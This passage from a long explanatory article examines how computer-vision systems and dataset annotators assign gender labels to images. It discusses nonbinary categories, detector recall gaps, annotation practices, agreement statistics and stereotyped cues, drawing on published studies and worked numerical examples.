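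Their software treated nonbinary people as one group, so it couldn't distinguish agender people, who have no gender, from genderfluid people, whose gender changes over time. The researchers noticed that their best classifier was more likely to mislabel people of colour and LGBTQ people, as well as people with glasses or heavy makeup. Since the three probabilities still sum to 1, each person gets exactly one label, although some trans women, for example, are also nonbinary.

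Adding more gender categories doesn't help a classifier distinguish people who look alike, such as Robin and Robin's twin sister, Sam. The most accurate classifier gives everyone who looks alike the most common gender among them, so it would rarely label anyone "nonbinary" in a population where only 600 people in 100,000 are nonbinary.

Models and annotators seem to use a nonbinary label very rarely. In one experiment, *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* offered a VLM "nonbinary" as an option, and the model chose it for 332 of 5,675,715 figures, about one in 17,000. The images were AI-generated, so the figures had no true identity to compare the labels with. In *FACET* (2023), a dataset of real photographs for testing fairness, human annotators used the label "non-binary presentation" for 3 of the 4,609 people in the "lawman" class.

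The language the models learned from may be part of the reason. *Gender trouble in language models* found that text-only models rarely predict "nonbinary" as someone's gender, and that some assign such words a lower probability than the unrelated word "windscreen".

A developer could make the software use the third label more often by penalising missed nonbinary people more heavily during training. Suppose the software then correctly labelled half of the 600 nonbinary people in the example, and wrongly gave the nonbinary label to 1% of everyone else. The label would be correct for 300 people and wrong for 994, so more than three-quarters of the people labelled nonbinary would not be nonbinary.

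Such a detector would also have to learn what a nonbinary person looks like, but nonbinary people share no particular look, so it would learn whatever was common in its training pictures. Quaresmini and Zanotti considered using AI-generated pictures of nonbinary people as training data, because the existing collections are not public and researchers typically took the pictures from social networks without consent. They warn that this could reinforce stereotypes, and note that image generators often give nonbinary people features such as purple hair. A classifier trained on those pictures might label a woman with purple hair nonbinary and miss Robin.

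Critics also worry about who would use a "nonbinary" label. Beretta describes a security system that treats a departure from gender norms as a sign of danger, and asks whether including nonbinary people in computer vision would expose them to more surveillance. The example is hypothetical, but the label would make such a system easier to build. Someone with access to a camera network could search for "nonbinary" just as existing products let police search for "male" or "female". A system with only two labels misclassifies nonbinary people but makes them harder to pick out.

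### A continuous scale

Another proposal is to replace the categories with a scale from masculine to feminine. Beretta found three papers that treat gender as perceived presentation and describe it through visual traits that people associate with men or women. A scale can place someone in the middle, and a small change in appearance doesn't change the result abruptly. A scale also makes it clearer that the software is describing appearance.

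An ordinary classifier's probability runs from 0 to 1, but it doesn't measure how masculine or feminine someone looks. Clarifai's 0.500002 for the young woman by the statue meant that the software gave the two labels almost equal probability, not that she looked androgynous. To build a scale that does measure appearance, developers would need people to rate how masculine or feminine each picture looks, and train the model to predict the ratings.

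A single line between two ends still has no place for someone who is agender. It also has the same weakness as the softmax formula, because a beard and lipstick can cancel out and leave a person at the same point as someone with neither. Two separate scales, one for masculine and one for feminine appearance, would distinguish these two people. But both approaches measure appearance, not identity. A shop deciding whether to show an advertisement for men or for women will also pick a cut-off point, which sorts people into two categories again.

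### Letting the software abstain

A developer can also have the software output a label only when the larger probability is at least, say, 0.95, and return "unclear" otherwise. This prevents guesses about pictures that show very little, and it would have left the woman by the statue unlabelled.

The threshold doesn't prevent confident mistakes. Clarifai's service gave the wrong label to a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket, and its score of 0.951 would have passed the threshold. Wrong labels would also pass for nonbinary people whose appearance fits the software's pattern for a typical man or woman.

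In practice, models mostly abstain when the picture is bad. *A Large Scale Analysis* set aside 302,829 images of people in which its VLM found no clearly recognisable gender, then inspected a sample to see whether these people might look nonbinary. Most were hidden by shade or clothing, very small, or blurred. Others were infants, isolated body parts or nonhuman creatures.

*Beyond Content* (2025), a study of how grammatical gender affects AI-generated pictures, asked three models to answer "male", "female" or "neither". The researchers also recorded "neither" whenever no two models agreed, then excluded all the "neither" pictures from the percentages. This makes sense for comparing men and women, but it leaves anyone the software declines to classify out of the results.

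Benchmarks can also discourage models from abstaining. Elobaid counted a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model could never score better by refusing than by guessing. None of the four models refused on any of the images.

Removing the gender classifier is the strictest form of abstention, but other parts of a system can still assign gender. Google's service had no gender classifier in 2019, yet its general labels for an image of a trans man with long wavy hair and red lipstick included "lady", with a score of 0.864.

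### Letting people correct the label

Quaresmini and Zanotti's proposed system lets people correct its label, as they might correct a person who misgendered them. It classifies a photograph of the user's face and shows the label for the user to check. The user has five seconds to type "man", "woman" or "non-binary". If they type nothing, the system keeps its label.

This is the only one of the four proposals that can give Robin and Sam different labels when their photographs look the same, because it adds information that isn't in the photographs. It also doesn't require the model to recognise nonbinary people. Quaresmini and Zanotti train their model on pictures labelled male or female, so its initial accuracy for nonbinary people is zero and every correct "non-binary" label comes from a user. With consent, they would use the corrected photographs to train later versions. That could revive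 the attempt to identify nonbinary people by appearance, although users could still correct the label.

The software treats silence as agreement, so a wrong label stays if the user is distracted or doesn't want to come out in front of other people. In the published procedure, the software keeps its original guess even when a user types an answer that isn't on its list, such as "agender", unless the developers extend the list. The proposal also sets aside people who reject all such labels.

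It works only where the person knows about the classification and can respond, which in practice means apps on phones. It can't help someone who walks past a billboard with a camera. Quaresmini and Zanotti would also rule out any use in which getting a service or an advantage depends on the label, partly because people could lie to get it. This excludes some uses that companies and researchers have had in mind, such as controlling access to women-only spaces.

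Quaresmini and Zanotti raise the objection that an app could simply ask users their gender, and they largely accept it. They agree that their system is slower and less automatic, but say that fairness justifies this. That defends the system only in comparison with ordinary gender classifiers. Compared with a question on a form, their system adds a guess that may be wrong and may hurt users before they can correct it. Its main practical advantage is that people who are happy with the guess don't have to type anything.

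Keyes objects to the guess itself. Being trans means knowing one's gender better than the people who assigned it, Keyes argues, so a trans-inclusive system for assigning gender without consent is "a contradiction in terms". The right to correct the software partly answers this objection, because the person has the final say. But the person also has to make the corrections, and Quaresmini and Zanotti acknowledge that this burden may itself be unjust. In the illustrative population, a cisgender person would have to correct the software about once in 100 times, and a trans or nonbinary person more than half the time.

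## Errors in finding the person before gender is assigned

A gender classifier usually works on a cropped picture of one person, and a person detector decides where to crop. If the detector misses someone, that person gets no gender label, however accurate the classifier is. The detector can also mistake a shop mannequin for a person, and the classifier may then assign the mannequin a gender.

### How a detector finds people

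A detector proposes many candidate boxes for an image, gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1, and discards those below a threshold. With a low threshold, the detector finds more people but also keeps more boxes around things that aren't people. Girrbach and colleagues used a threshold of 0.25, the default for YOLO11, because they could filter out false boxes later but couldn't recover people the detector had missed.

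To test a detector, researchers compare its boxes with reference boxes, which people usually draw by hand. The standard measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

Suppose the reference box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 50 pixels too low. The boxes share 15,000 pixels and together cover 25,000, so the IoU is 0.6. This counts as finding the person if the test requires an IoU of 0.5, but as a miss if it requires 0.75.

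Recall is the share of reference boxes that the detector matches. At a strict IoU threshold, recall can be low even when the detector found the people, because its boxes may not overlap the reference boxes closely enough. In one example from Girrbach and colleagues, the reference box covered only a person's head and torso, while YOLO11 boxed the whole body.

### Missing women in pictures from Congress

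*Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues, 2020) tested Google Cloud Vision on official portraits of members of the US Congress and on pictures these politicians had posted on Twitter. The service's object-recognition module both found people and labelled them as men or women, without a separate gender classifier. Google has since removed the gender labels. For 9,250 of the Twitter pictures, the researchers paid online workers to say whether they saw any men or women, and compared the software's output with the workers' answers.

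Each portrait shows one person in business clothes looking at the camera, which should have made them easy to recognise. The software recognised 85.8% of the men and 75.5% of the women. In the Twitter pictures, it recognised 45.3% of the men and 25.8% of the women whom the workers saw. It rarely reported a man or woman whom the workers hadn't seen.

These figures reflect both detection and gender assignment, because the module did the two together. A woman it labelled as a man would count as unrecognised, just like a woman it missed. The researchers also chose the Twitter sample to include more pictures with unusual content, so the rates may not hold for all the politicians' tweets.

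A gap of this size changes a count noticeably. Suppose a collection shows 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and a detector has a recall of 75% for women and 85% for men. It finds 750 women and 850 men, so the detected set is 46.9% women before any gender classifier runs. With the Twitter rates, the share would be 36.3%. The share depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so a detector that found 30% of each group would still give the correct 50%. Someone who knows both rates can correct the total, but any further analysis will still leave out the people the detector missed.

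The software also labeled women and men differently. After adjusting for age, race and party, Schwemmer and colleagues found that women received 5.3 labels for physical traits per portrait, compared with 1.8 for men, and 3 labels for occupation, compared with 4.7 for men. Everyone in the portraits had the same job, but the only occupation the software gave to women more often than to men was "television presenter". Men were more likely to be labeled "spokesperson", "military officer" or "white collar worker".

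Many of these labels were defensible individually, since the women did have hair and some of the men had been in business, but the software was biased in which true labels it applied. It gave the label "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and very few of the men, although women were only about 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair. Amazon's and Microsoft's services showed similar patterns. Amazon's labelled some congresswomen "girl", "teen" or "kid", although the youngest person in the collection was 34.

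### Smaller gaps in later tests

Detectors in later tests show much smaller gender gaps. *FACET* measured the recall of a detector, Mask R-CNN, by perceived gender presentation. At an IoU (box overlap) threshold of 0.5, it found 99.3% of people with more stereotypically male attributes, 99.0% of people with more stereotypically female ones, and 98.0% of people whom annotators placed outside the binary. At 0.75, the figures were 88.0%, 84.7% and 88.0%. So the detector found nearly everyone, but placed its boxes less precisely around people with more stereotypically female attributes. Annotators placed only 95 people in the whole dataset outside the binary, too few for firm conclusions about that group.

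In 2025, Xiang and colleagues tested four detectors on four collections. The table lists recall for women, then men, averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Collection | Source of the gender label | DETR | Faster R-CNN | Deformable DETR | DDOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Annotators | 0.87 / 0.89 | 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.82 / 0.85 |
| MIAP | Annotators | 0.79 / 0.73 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.81 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
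| FACET | Annotators | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.79 / 0.80 |
| Xiang and colleagues' own | Pronouns people reported (she / he) | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.93 |

Most gaps are three points or less, and on MIAP every detector did better on women. Girrbach and colleagues also got mixed results with YOLO11, whose recall was slightly higher for men on the Phase dataset and slightly higher for women on FACET. They concluded that the differences come from the datasets, not from bias in the detector.

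Pose probably explains some of this. Xiang and colleagues linked detection errors to people lying down, hugging, or having part of their body hidden. When they looked only at pictures in which most of the body was visible, Faster R-CNN no longer showed a significant difference by skin tone. They didn't report the same check for gender. Even if pose explained the whole gender gap, a count of women and men would still be wrong, because the detector would miss more women in any collection where women are hugging someone more often than men are.

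Face detectors can have the opposite gap, finding women more often than men. On WIDER FACE, a public collection of face photographs, a detector called RetinaFace had an average recall of 0.74 for women and 0.69 for men. In their own collection, Xiang and colleagues traced part of the difference to baldness, which makes a face harder to locate. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) tested the effect of leaving one sex out of the training pictures. Leaving out women's faces made the detector worse at finding women but narrowed the gap, presumably because it had been better at finding women to begin with. Leaving out men's faces widened the gap. An advertising screen that counts faces could therefore overstate the share of women in a crowd, while a system that counts whole bodies could understate it.

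### Boxes around the wrong thing

Girrbach and colleagues had a person check 200 of the LAION images that YOLO11 had processed. The detector had missed at least one person in 7.5% of them, and in 10% it had put a box around something that wasn't human. If such a box contains a statue, for example, a classifier with only two outputs will count the statue as a man or a woman. Girrbach and colleagues' own classifier could reject the box as "unclear".

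Posters are a harder case because a box around the person on a poster may be correct. A researcher studying who appears in photographs might want to count that person, but a shop counting its visitors would not. A detector can't be used to determine whether the box is an error without information about what the count is for.

Other boxes contain a real person but too little detail to judge gender. Girrbach and colleagues chose their 30-pixel limit by shrinking 1,286 pictures of people step by step and checking when a VLM's gender labels stopped reliably matching human ones. The limit removed about 28% of the boxes, which avoids many guesses, but the resulting statistics describe only people who appear large enough to pass the filter. If men stand in the background more often than women, the filter raises women's share of the remaining boxes.

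In a group, the gender label can end up on the wrong person. A box around one person often includes part of someone else, and the classifier may respond to the neighbour's beard or dress. Many detectors also delete boxes that overlap heavily, assuming they are duplicates, so two people hugging can be detected as one. Girrbach and colleagues' "mixed" label can catch some of these boxes, but their models applied it inconsistently. Of the boxes that InternVL3 or Phi-3.5 labelled "mixed", only 27% received that label from both models.

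Labeling whole images without boxes makes this problem worse. Earlier research on COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, took gender from the captions. If any caption mentioned a man or a woman, the image got that gender, and the researchers dropped images whose captions mentioned both. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) checked these labels by asking three online workers for the gender of each sufficiently large person. Zhao and colleagues then gave each image the gender of its largest person, or "both" if someone of the other gender was more than half that size.

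The new annotations agreed with the gender taken from the captions for 66.3% of the 5,413 images that had one, and disagreed for 1.4%. Annotators could not reliably assign a single gender to the other 32.3%, for instance because the person was too small or the image showed people of different genders. Among the images with a clear answer, the captions were right 98% of the time. A test that left out the unclear images would therefore have made the caption method look excellent, although about a third of its labels had no sound basis and some caption writers had probably guessed.

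The method also left out many images that had a clear answer. Zhao and colleagues could label 10,780 images, but the captions gave the matching gender for only 3,591 of them.

### Counting ties and handbags

Some audits count the objects that appear with men and women to check whether a dataset or an image generator repeats stereotypes. *Analysing Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models using Object Detection* (Mannering, 2023) used 50 prompts such as "A man holding an item", each in versions for a man, woman, boy and girl. The image generator Stable Diffusion made five pictures for each version, 1,000 in total, and the detector YOLOv3 counted the objects in them. Because the prompt states the gender, the audit needs no gender classifier. But the comparison still depends on the detector finding a tie on a woman as reliably as on a man.

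Mannering raises this problem but does not measure it. The last column below, calculated from the counts, gives the ratio of recall rates that would produce the whole gap if the pictures contained equal numbers of the object and the detector made no false detections.

| Object | Male prompts | Female prompts | Recall ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 38 | 5 | 7.6 |
| Handbag | 7 | 25 | 3.6 |
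| Mobile phone | 35 | 29 | 1.2 |

The phone result could easily be an error. If YOLOv3 found 90% of the phones in the male pictures and 75% in the female ones, the true numbers would be about 39 each. The tie result is much less likely to be an error, because the detector would have to miss nearly all of the women's ties.

Handbag detection is less reliable than it seems, because software can recognize the same thing more often in women than in men. In the congressional portraits, Google's software applied the label "smile" to more than 90% of the women and fewer than 25% of the men, although Schwemmer and colleagues counted 91% of the women and 86% of the men as smiling. If only smiling people got the label, the software was over three times as likely to detect a woman's smile as a man's. A smile is more ambiguous than a handbag, so YOLOv3's handbag detection was probably less skewed. But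 a detector might also label a man's shoulder bag as a backpack, and it can't count objects for which it has no category.

Missed objects also make it harder to compare image generators. Mannering measured bias by the p-value of a statistical test, with a lower value meaning more bias, and got 0.000009 for Stable Diffusion and 0.04 for DALL·E mini. YOLOv3 found far fewer objects in DALL·E mini's pictures, many of which were hard to recognise. With fewer objects, the same imbalance gives a higher p-value, so DALL·E mini could look less biased only because its pictures are worse. Mannering acknowledges that having fewer detections may explain the difference.

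Audits that infer gender from images may also be wrong because the software misses the person or mislabels them. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) compared seven automated tools with manual labels. None measured the bias fully accurately, and some overestimated it by up to 26.95%. All three image generators in the study were biased towards male images, so these tools exaggerated a real imbalance.

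### What better detectors can fix

Detectors keep improving, so many of these errors should become rarer. On FACET, the smallest version of YOLO11 found 89% of people at an IoU of 0.5 and the largest found 96%. A better detector will miss fewer people who are in plain view, put fewer boxes around statues, and separate people in a group more accurately. Better object detection would also make counts of ties and handbags more reliable.

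Better detection won't make a person's gender visible when they are far away or have their back to the camera. Zhao and colleagues took their boxes from COCO's annotations, not from a detector, and used only boxes of at least 5,500 pixels (about 74 by 74), so in effect they had a perfect detector and no very small people. The workers labeling gender were still unsure about 26.6% of the 28,315 people and reached no consensus on another 2.2%. Better detection may raise the share of unclear cases, because the people current detectors miss are often partly hidden.

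## How annotators and captions produce gender labels

Developers need photographs with gender labels to train and test a classifier. They rarely ask the people in the photographs their gender. Instead, the labels usually come from hired annotators who look at the photographs, captions that contain words such as "man" or "woman", or an existing model.

Hired annotators often work through a crowdsourcing website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where they answer long series of short questions. Zhao and colleagues recruited workers on Mechanical Turk and paid them $10 an hour. Captions cost less because someone has already written them and a program only has to search them for gendered words. A model can label collections too large for human annotators, such as LAION-400M.

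Some teams combine sources. The gender labels in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), a set of politicians' portraits, are based on each politician's name, any title such as "Mr" or "Ms", and the photograph. For Diversity in Faces, IBM collected both automatic gender estimates and labels from crowdworkers.

### Labels without an explanation

Most database creators say much less about their labels. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) examined the documentation of 92 image databases found through research papers on facial analysis from 2014 to 2019. In 33 of them, every image had a label for gender, race or both. All 33 had gender labels, and 15 also had race labels.

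Only four of the 33 datasets (12%) came with a description of how the gender labels were assigned. Only two (6%), PPB and Diversity in Faces, also gave a source for their gender categories. Creators described the process for race labels more often, in six of 15 datasets (40%), perhaps because they thought gender was too obvious to need an explanation.

PubFig, a collection of images of public figures, has the labels "male" and "attractive woman" but no "female" or "attractive man". Only one of the 33 databases, RAF-DB, used a third gender label, "unsure", which it gave to 5% of people.

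Without documentation, later users have to work out what the labels mean. For example, *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) audits a dataset of 202,599 celebrity pictures that researchers often use to study fairness. It treats CelebA's gender labels as perceived categories because they reflect how someone classified the celebrities by appearance. Many celebrities have said publicly how they identify, so better information was available for at least some people in the dataset.

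### Guessing when the picture doesn't show gender

Five people captioned each image in COCO. The rule for turning captions into gender labels ignores gender-neutral captions, so one caption that mentions a man can get the image labeled male if no caption mentions a woman. This is one reason the rule labels many images that can't be given a single gender. Suppose a picture shows a distant surfer, and each writer has a 20% chance of writing "man" and otherwise writes "person". The chance that at least one writes "man" is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so the rule would usually label the surfer male even though most of the writers hadn't mentioned gender.

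Sometimes all of an image's caption writers guess the person's gender. *Fairness in AI Systems* (2023) gives examples from COCO in which every writer called the person a man although the image doesn't make the gender clear. One of the captions is "A man surfing some waves". The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common this is.

In *REVISE*, a paper about a tool for finding bias in image datasets, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) examined the gender labels on images where a person's gender was unlikely to be identifiable. They counted an image as meeting this test if the person covered fewer than 1,000 pixels or if Amazon's Rekognition found no face. Of the COCO images that met the test, 77% were labeled "male". In a sample of 100,000 images from Google's Open Images collection, the figure was 69%.

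Among these images, male labels were 4.5 times as common as female ones in outdoor transport scenes and 2.9 times as common on sports fields and in parks, but only 1.2 times as common in shops and restaurants. Wang and colleagues infer that annotators rely on the surroundings when the person provides no cues. A researcher who uses the labels to study which gender appears with vehicles will partly measure the annotators' expectations.

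Some of the excess male labels behind the 77% figure may be correct. Someone photographed from behind may have long hair and a dress, so gender presentation can be visible even when the face isn't. Men may also be more common in these pictures. Zhao and colleagues' workers labeled as male about 67% of the people in COCO to whom they could assign a gender. If the unidentifiable people have the same mix, the labels overstate the share of men by 10 percentage points, not 27. But we can't tell the mix from the pictures, and Wang and colleagues recommend removing gender labels from images where gender definitely can't be determined.

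### Random mistakes and shared bias

To see how such guesses affect a count, suppose a collection contains 5,000 women and 5,000 men. Annotators can identify 8,000 of them, half women and half men, and label them all correctly. The other 2,000, also half women and half men, are too small or too hidden to identify, and the annotators label 77% of them male.

| | People | Labelled male | Labelled female |
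|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | 8,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Unidentifiable | 2,000 | 1,540 | 460 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 5,540 (55.4%) | 4,460 (44.6%) |

The collection is balanced, but it looks 55.4% male. For any balanced collection in which annotators label the identifiable people correctly, the formula is:

apparent male share = 0.5 + u × (b − 0.5)

Here u is the share of people who can't be identified and b is the share of them that annotators label male. The size of the collection isn't in the formula, so adding more photographs of the same kind doesn't reduce the error.

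Random mistakes affect a count much less. Suppose the annotators could identify all 10,000 people but clicked the wrong button 5% of the time. They would label about 250 men female and about 250 women male, and these mistakes would nearly cancel out. The total for men would typically be off by about 22, compared with 540 in the example above. About 500 people would still have the wrong label, which matters if anyone uses the labels individually. The mistakes also cancel less in an unbalanced collection. At the same error rate, a collection that is 90% male would be labeled 86% male.

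The usual way to reduce labeling mistakes is to ask several annotators and take the majority answer. If three annotators each make independent mistakes 5% of the time, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. But voting makes a shared bias worse. If each annotator has a 77% chance of labeling an unidentifiable person male, a majority of three will label the person male 87% of the time, and a majority of five 92% of the time.

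### Why annotators can agree and still be wrong

Dataset creators often report how much their annotators agreed, and agreement on gender is high. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, had three workers label each of 35,347 people in web photographs as "man", "woman" or "unsure". In the larger of the collection's two parts, all three workers gave the same answer on gender for 92.5% of people, but on age for only 48.8%.

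The standard statistic for this, Fleiss' kappa, adjusts for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In Garcia and colleagues' data, any two workers agreed on gender about 95% of the time, compared with about 53% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.89. The formula uses only the annotators' answers, so if three workers all label Robin, the nonbinary person with short hair, a man, kappa goes up even though all three are wrong about Robin's gender identity.

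Two annotators agreed on the gender of every face (kappa = 1.00) in *SynPAIN* (2025), a collection of artificial faces for research on detecting pain. The paper takes this as a sign that the labels are unambiguous. They may be unambiguous descriptions of how the faces look, but they can't match anyone's gender identity because the faces don't belong to real people.

Çamcı, Akdeniz and colleagues (2025), in *Gender perception of pareidolia faces in emergency department patients*, used images of objects in which people tend to see a face, such as mountains and coffee cups. The 50 patients had to say whether each face they saw was male or female. They answered "male" 81% of the time, with almost no difference between male patients (82%) and female patients (80%). Balancing men and women among the annotators would therefore hardly have changed the result. The study used only ten images, some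 of them scrambled, and the choice of objects may have favoured "male". *Male or Female?* attributes part of the male bias in its own results to the pictures it used.

High agreement is still evidence that a group of annotators perceives gender consistently, but researchers can also raise agreement by choosing which annotators or pictures to include. Zhao and colleagues put five test images into every batch of 50 and accepted work only from people who labelled all five correctly. They treated a label as correct if five annotators, including one of the researchers, had agreed on it. This removes careless workers, but it could also remove people who perceive gender differently from the research team.

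PubFig includes only labels that three workers agreed on, which removes the pictures that annotators disagree about. In Zhao and colleagues' data, contradictory gender labels were most common for children, people with hidden faces and people who didn't fit gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair. Dropping disputed pictures therefore overrepresents people who look the way annotators expect.

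### Who the annotators are and what they see

Garcia and colleagues surveyed their 84 workers, of whom 73.8% were from the United States and 20.2% from India. None reported a gender other than man or woman. Zhao and colleagues' workers were 77.1% white and 63.2% male. According to *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), crowdworkers are disproportionately male in most of the world but not in the United States.

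An annotator's own gender seems to have little effect on the gender labels they assign. Zhao and colleagues compared pairs of workers who had labelled the same person. The average difference between their answers was 0.109 for workers of the same gender and 0.112 for workers of different genders. The researchers conclude that a different mix of workers would probably have produced similar labels. That is reasonable for the mix of men and women, but the comparison can't detect a bias that men and women share, and it doesn't show how workers from other countries would judge the same clothes and hairstyles.

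The material annotators see has a clearer effect on their labels. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) showed crowdworkers a social media user's image, text or both. Gender labels differed greatly between workers who saw only the image and those who saw only the text. Workers who saw both answered much like those who saw only the image, so they apparently gave the user's own words little weight.

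Annotators don't usually choose the question or the possible answers. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks observing work at two annotation companies. They found that people higher up imposed the categories, and that those people's interests and priorities shaped the annotators' work. An annotator may think Robin looks androgynous, but if the form has only two buttons, the dataset will not record that opinion.

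### How Google labelled 454,331 people

More Inclusive Annotations for People (MIAP) is one of the better-documented attempts to design such a form. Schumann, Ricco and colleagues created it at Google by relabelling 100,000 pictures from Open Images, and described it in *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021).

The original Open Images process combined finding people with labelling their gender. A model proposed labels for a whole image, such as "person" or "woman", and annotators confirmed or rejected them. Annotators then drew boxes only for the most specific confirmed labels. In one picture of a woman with several men in suits, annotators confirmed "person" and "woman", but the model never proposed "man", so they boxed the woman and left out the men. In another picture, a woman in military uniform had no box. When Schumann and colleagues had annotators box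 every person first, they found missing boxes in about 30% of the images.

Annotators then chose one of three options for each person's perceived gender presentation.

| Option | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Predominantly feminine | 100,672 | 22.2% |
| Predominantly masculine | 174,047 | 38.3% |
| Unknown | 179,612 | 39.5% |

The instructions warned annotators that norms of gender expression differ between cultures and change over time. They also said that "no single aspect of a person's appearance" defines gender expression; for example, someone can wear jewelry and still present as predominantly masculine. Annotators saw example pictures of people of different ages and cultures, including women with short hair. They were to choose "unknown" if the image didn't contain enough information, but could choose another option even when the face wasn't visible.

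Schumann and colleagues left out "non-binary" because it is a gender identity, which annotators can't see in a picture. They argue that datasets should include gender identity only when people can report their own. Omitting the label avoids treating a certain look as non-binary and is consistent with the other options, which describe presentation.

MIAP has no option for someone who is clearly visible but looks neither predominantly feminine nor predominantly masculine. An annotator would probably choose "unknown", as for a blurred figure in the distance, so researchers can't separate the two groups to test whether a detector misses androgynous people. Annotators for *FACET* could label the androgynous person "outside of the gender binary" and the blurred figure "cannot be determined". They used the first label too rarely for reliable statistics, but the distinction preserved some information.

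It is unclear how much the instructions reduced bias. Among people with a known label, the masculine share fell from 65.3% in the original annotations to 63.4% in MIAP. But Schumann and colleagues also added nearly 100,000 boxes, which could explain the change, and they didn't test the same pictures with and without the new instructions.

In the public version of MIAP, everyone marked "young" has "unknown" as their gender presentation. Schumann and colleagues ask people not to train gender classifiers on the data, and intend the gender labels for checking whether other models work equally well for different groups. According to MIAP's documentation, reproduced in *Data Cards* (2022), the labels will sometimes differ from a person's self-identified gender.

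### Shared associations with physical features

Under MIAP's instructions, annotators should not rely on any single feature. This may be difficult, because many features suggest a gender to most people on their own. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), Wan, Lin and Kreiss tested 316 descriptions of physical features, such as "a chiseled jawline". They asked 304 people in the United States to rate from 1 to 7 how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a nonbinary person had each feature. Each participant rated a given feature for only one gender, which made it harder to compare the genders directly.

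From 14,706 ratings, Wan and colleagues found that 53% of the descriptions were significantly more strongly associated with one gender than with the others. Raters agreed most about women and least about nonbinary people. One would expect this if people share ideas of what women and men look like but not of what nonbinary people look like.

The study used words, not photographs, so it doesn't directly show how people label images. Participants judged each feature on its own, and their answers may reflect stereotypes they know but don't believe. Still, the results help explain why annotators who have never met agree so often, since they bring many of the same associations to the task.

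A caption can still imply a gender after a writer removes its gendered words. If "a man" becomes "a person with a chiseled jawline", a program searching for "man" will no longer find a gender, but many readers will probably still imagine a man.

Models have learned some of these associations too. Wan and colleagues gave the same task to 16 language models, whose correlation with the human ratings ranged from 0.17 (GPT-OSS-20B) to 0.67 (Claude Opus 4.6). The models gave extreme ratings less often than people did, and some declined to answer, mostly when asked about nonbinary people. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that vision models can default to male when a picture shows no gender cues. Replacing human annotators with a model therefore doesn't guarantee labels free of the annotators' biases.

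### What an "unknown" option can fix

Dataset creators can reasonably reply that much of this comes from forcing annotators to guess. Clearer instructions and an "unknown" option help. In the example with 10,000 people, if annotators marked all 2,000 unidentifiable people "unknown", the known labels would be half male and half female. MIAP's annotators chose "unknown" for nearly two-fifths of people. If they had instead labeled 77% of those people male, a gender-balanced collection of the same size would have looked 60.7% male.

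The correction works fully only if annotators choose "unknown" equally often for women and men. They may not, because Gandolfo and Downing's experiments suggest that people need more visual evidence to register someone as female than as male. If annotators marked 20% of the 5,000 women "unknown" but only 10% of the 5,000 men, and labeled everyone else correctly, 52.9% of the known labels would be male.

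Annotators also need to know when to choose "unclear." Girrbach and colleagues told their models to name a gender only if they were sure and could see visual cues, but found the "unclear" category unstable because there is no clear standard for what counts as a cue. Human annotation schemes also differ on this. Under MIAP's rules, an annotator could label someone with a long braid "predominantly feminine" from behind, whereas Wang and colleagues would consider the same person's gender unlikely to be identifiable because no face is visible.

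Even a perfect standard for choosing "unknown" would apply only to pictures that show too little. Robin's photograph is sharp and well lit, and an annotator who is sure that Robin looks like a man has no reason to choose "unknown". Under MIAP's instructions, "predominantly masculine" would be a correct answer.

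## What classifiers use to decide, and how stereotypes enter

A developer who trains a classifier doesn't tell it which parts of a picture to use. Training only penalises it for giving the annotators' label a low probability. The usual penalty for each picture is:

loss = −ln P(label | image)

The loss is zero if the model gives the correct label a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

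Suppose a training set has equal numbers of men and women, and 10% of the men and 2% of the women wear a tie. Five out of six people in ties are then men. With no other information, a model that ignores ties gives each of these people a 50% chance of being a man, and its average loss on them is 0.69. A model that predicts 83% has an average loss of 0.45, so training pushes the model towards using the tie. The loss formula does not distinguish between a tie, a jaw and a football pitch in the background.

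Stereotyped cues such as the tie matter most when the person is hard to see. If a face makes the odds 99 to 1 that the label is "female", and the tie is independent evidence, the tie divides those odds by five, to about 20 to 1, and the model still answers "female". If the face is hidden, the odds start out even, and the tie makes them 5 to 1 for "male".

### Mascara instead of the iris

From 2007, several teams tried to predict gender from the texture of the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, and one reported an accuracy of almost 97%. *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?* (Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer, 2017) checked 3,000 infrared eye images from 750 men and 750 women and found visible makeup in just over 60% of the women's images and none of the men's. Mascara makes eyelashes look thicker and darker, and the software that isolates the iris often leaves some lashes in the picture.

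The average brightness of an image was enough to tell men from women with makeup more than 60% of the time, but it was no better than chance at telling men from women without makeup. A neural network given only the outline of the area covered by eyelids and lashes, with no iris texture, did about as well as networks whose input included the iris.

Some earlier results were also too high because the same people appeared in the training and test pictures. Kuehlkamp and colleagues averaged 77% accuracy on a dataset that allowed this and 61% on one that didn't. Their best method reached 66%.

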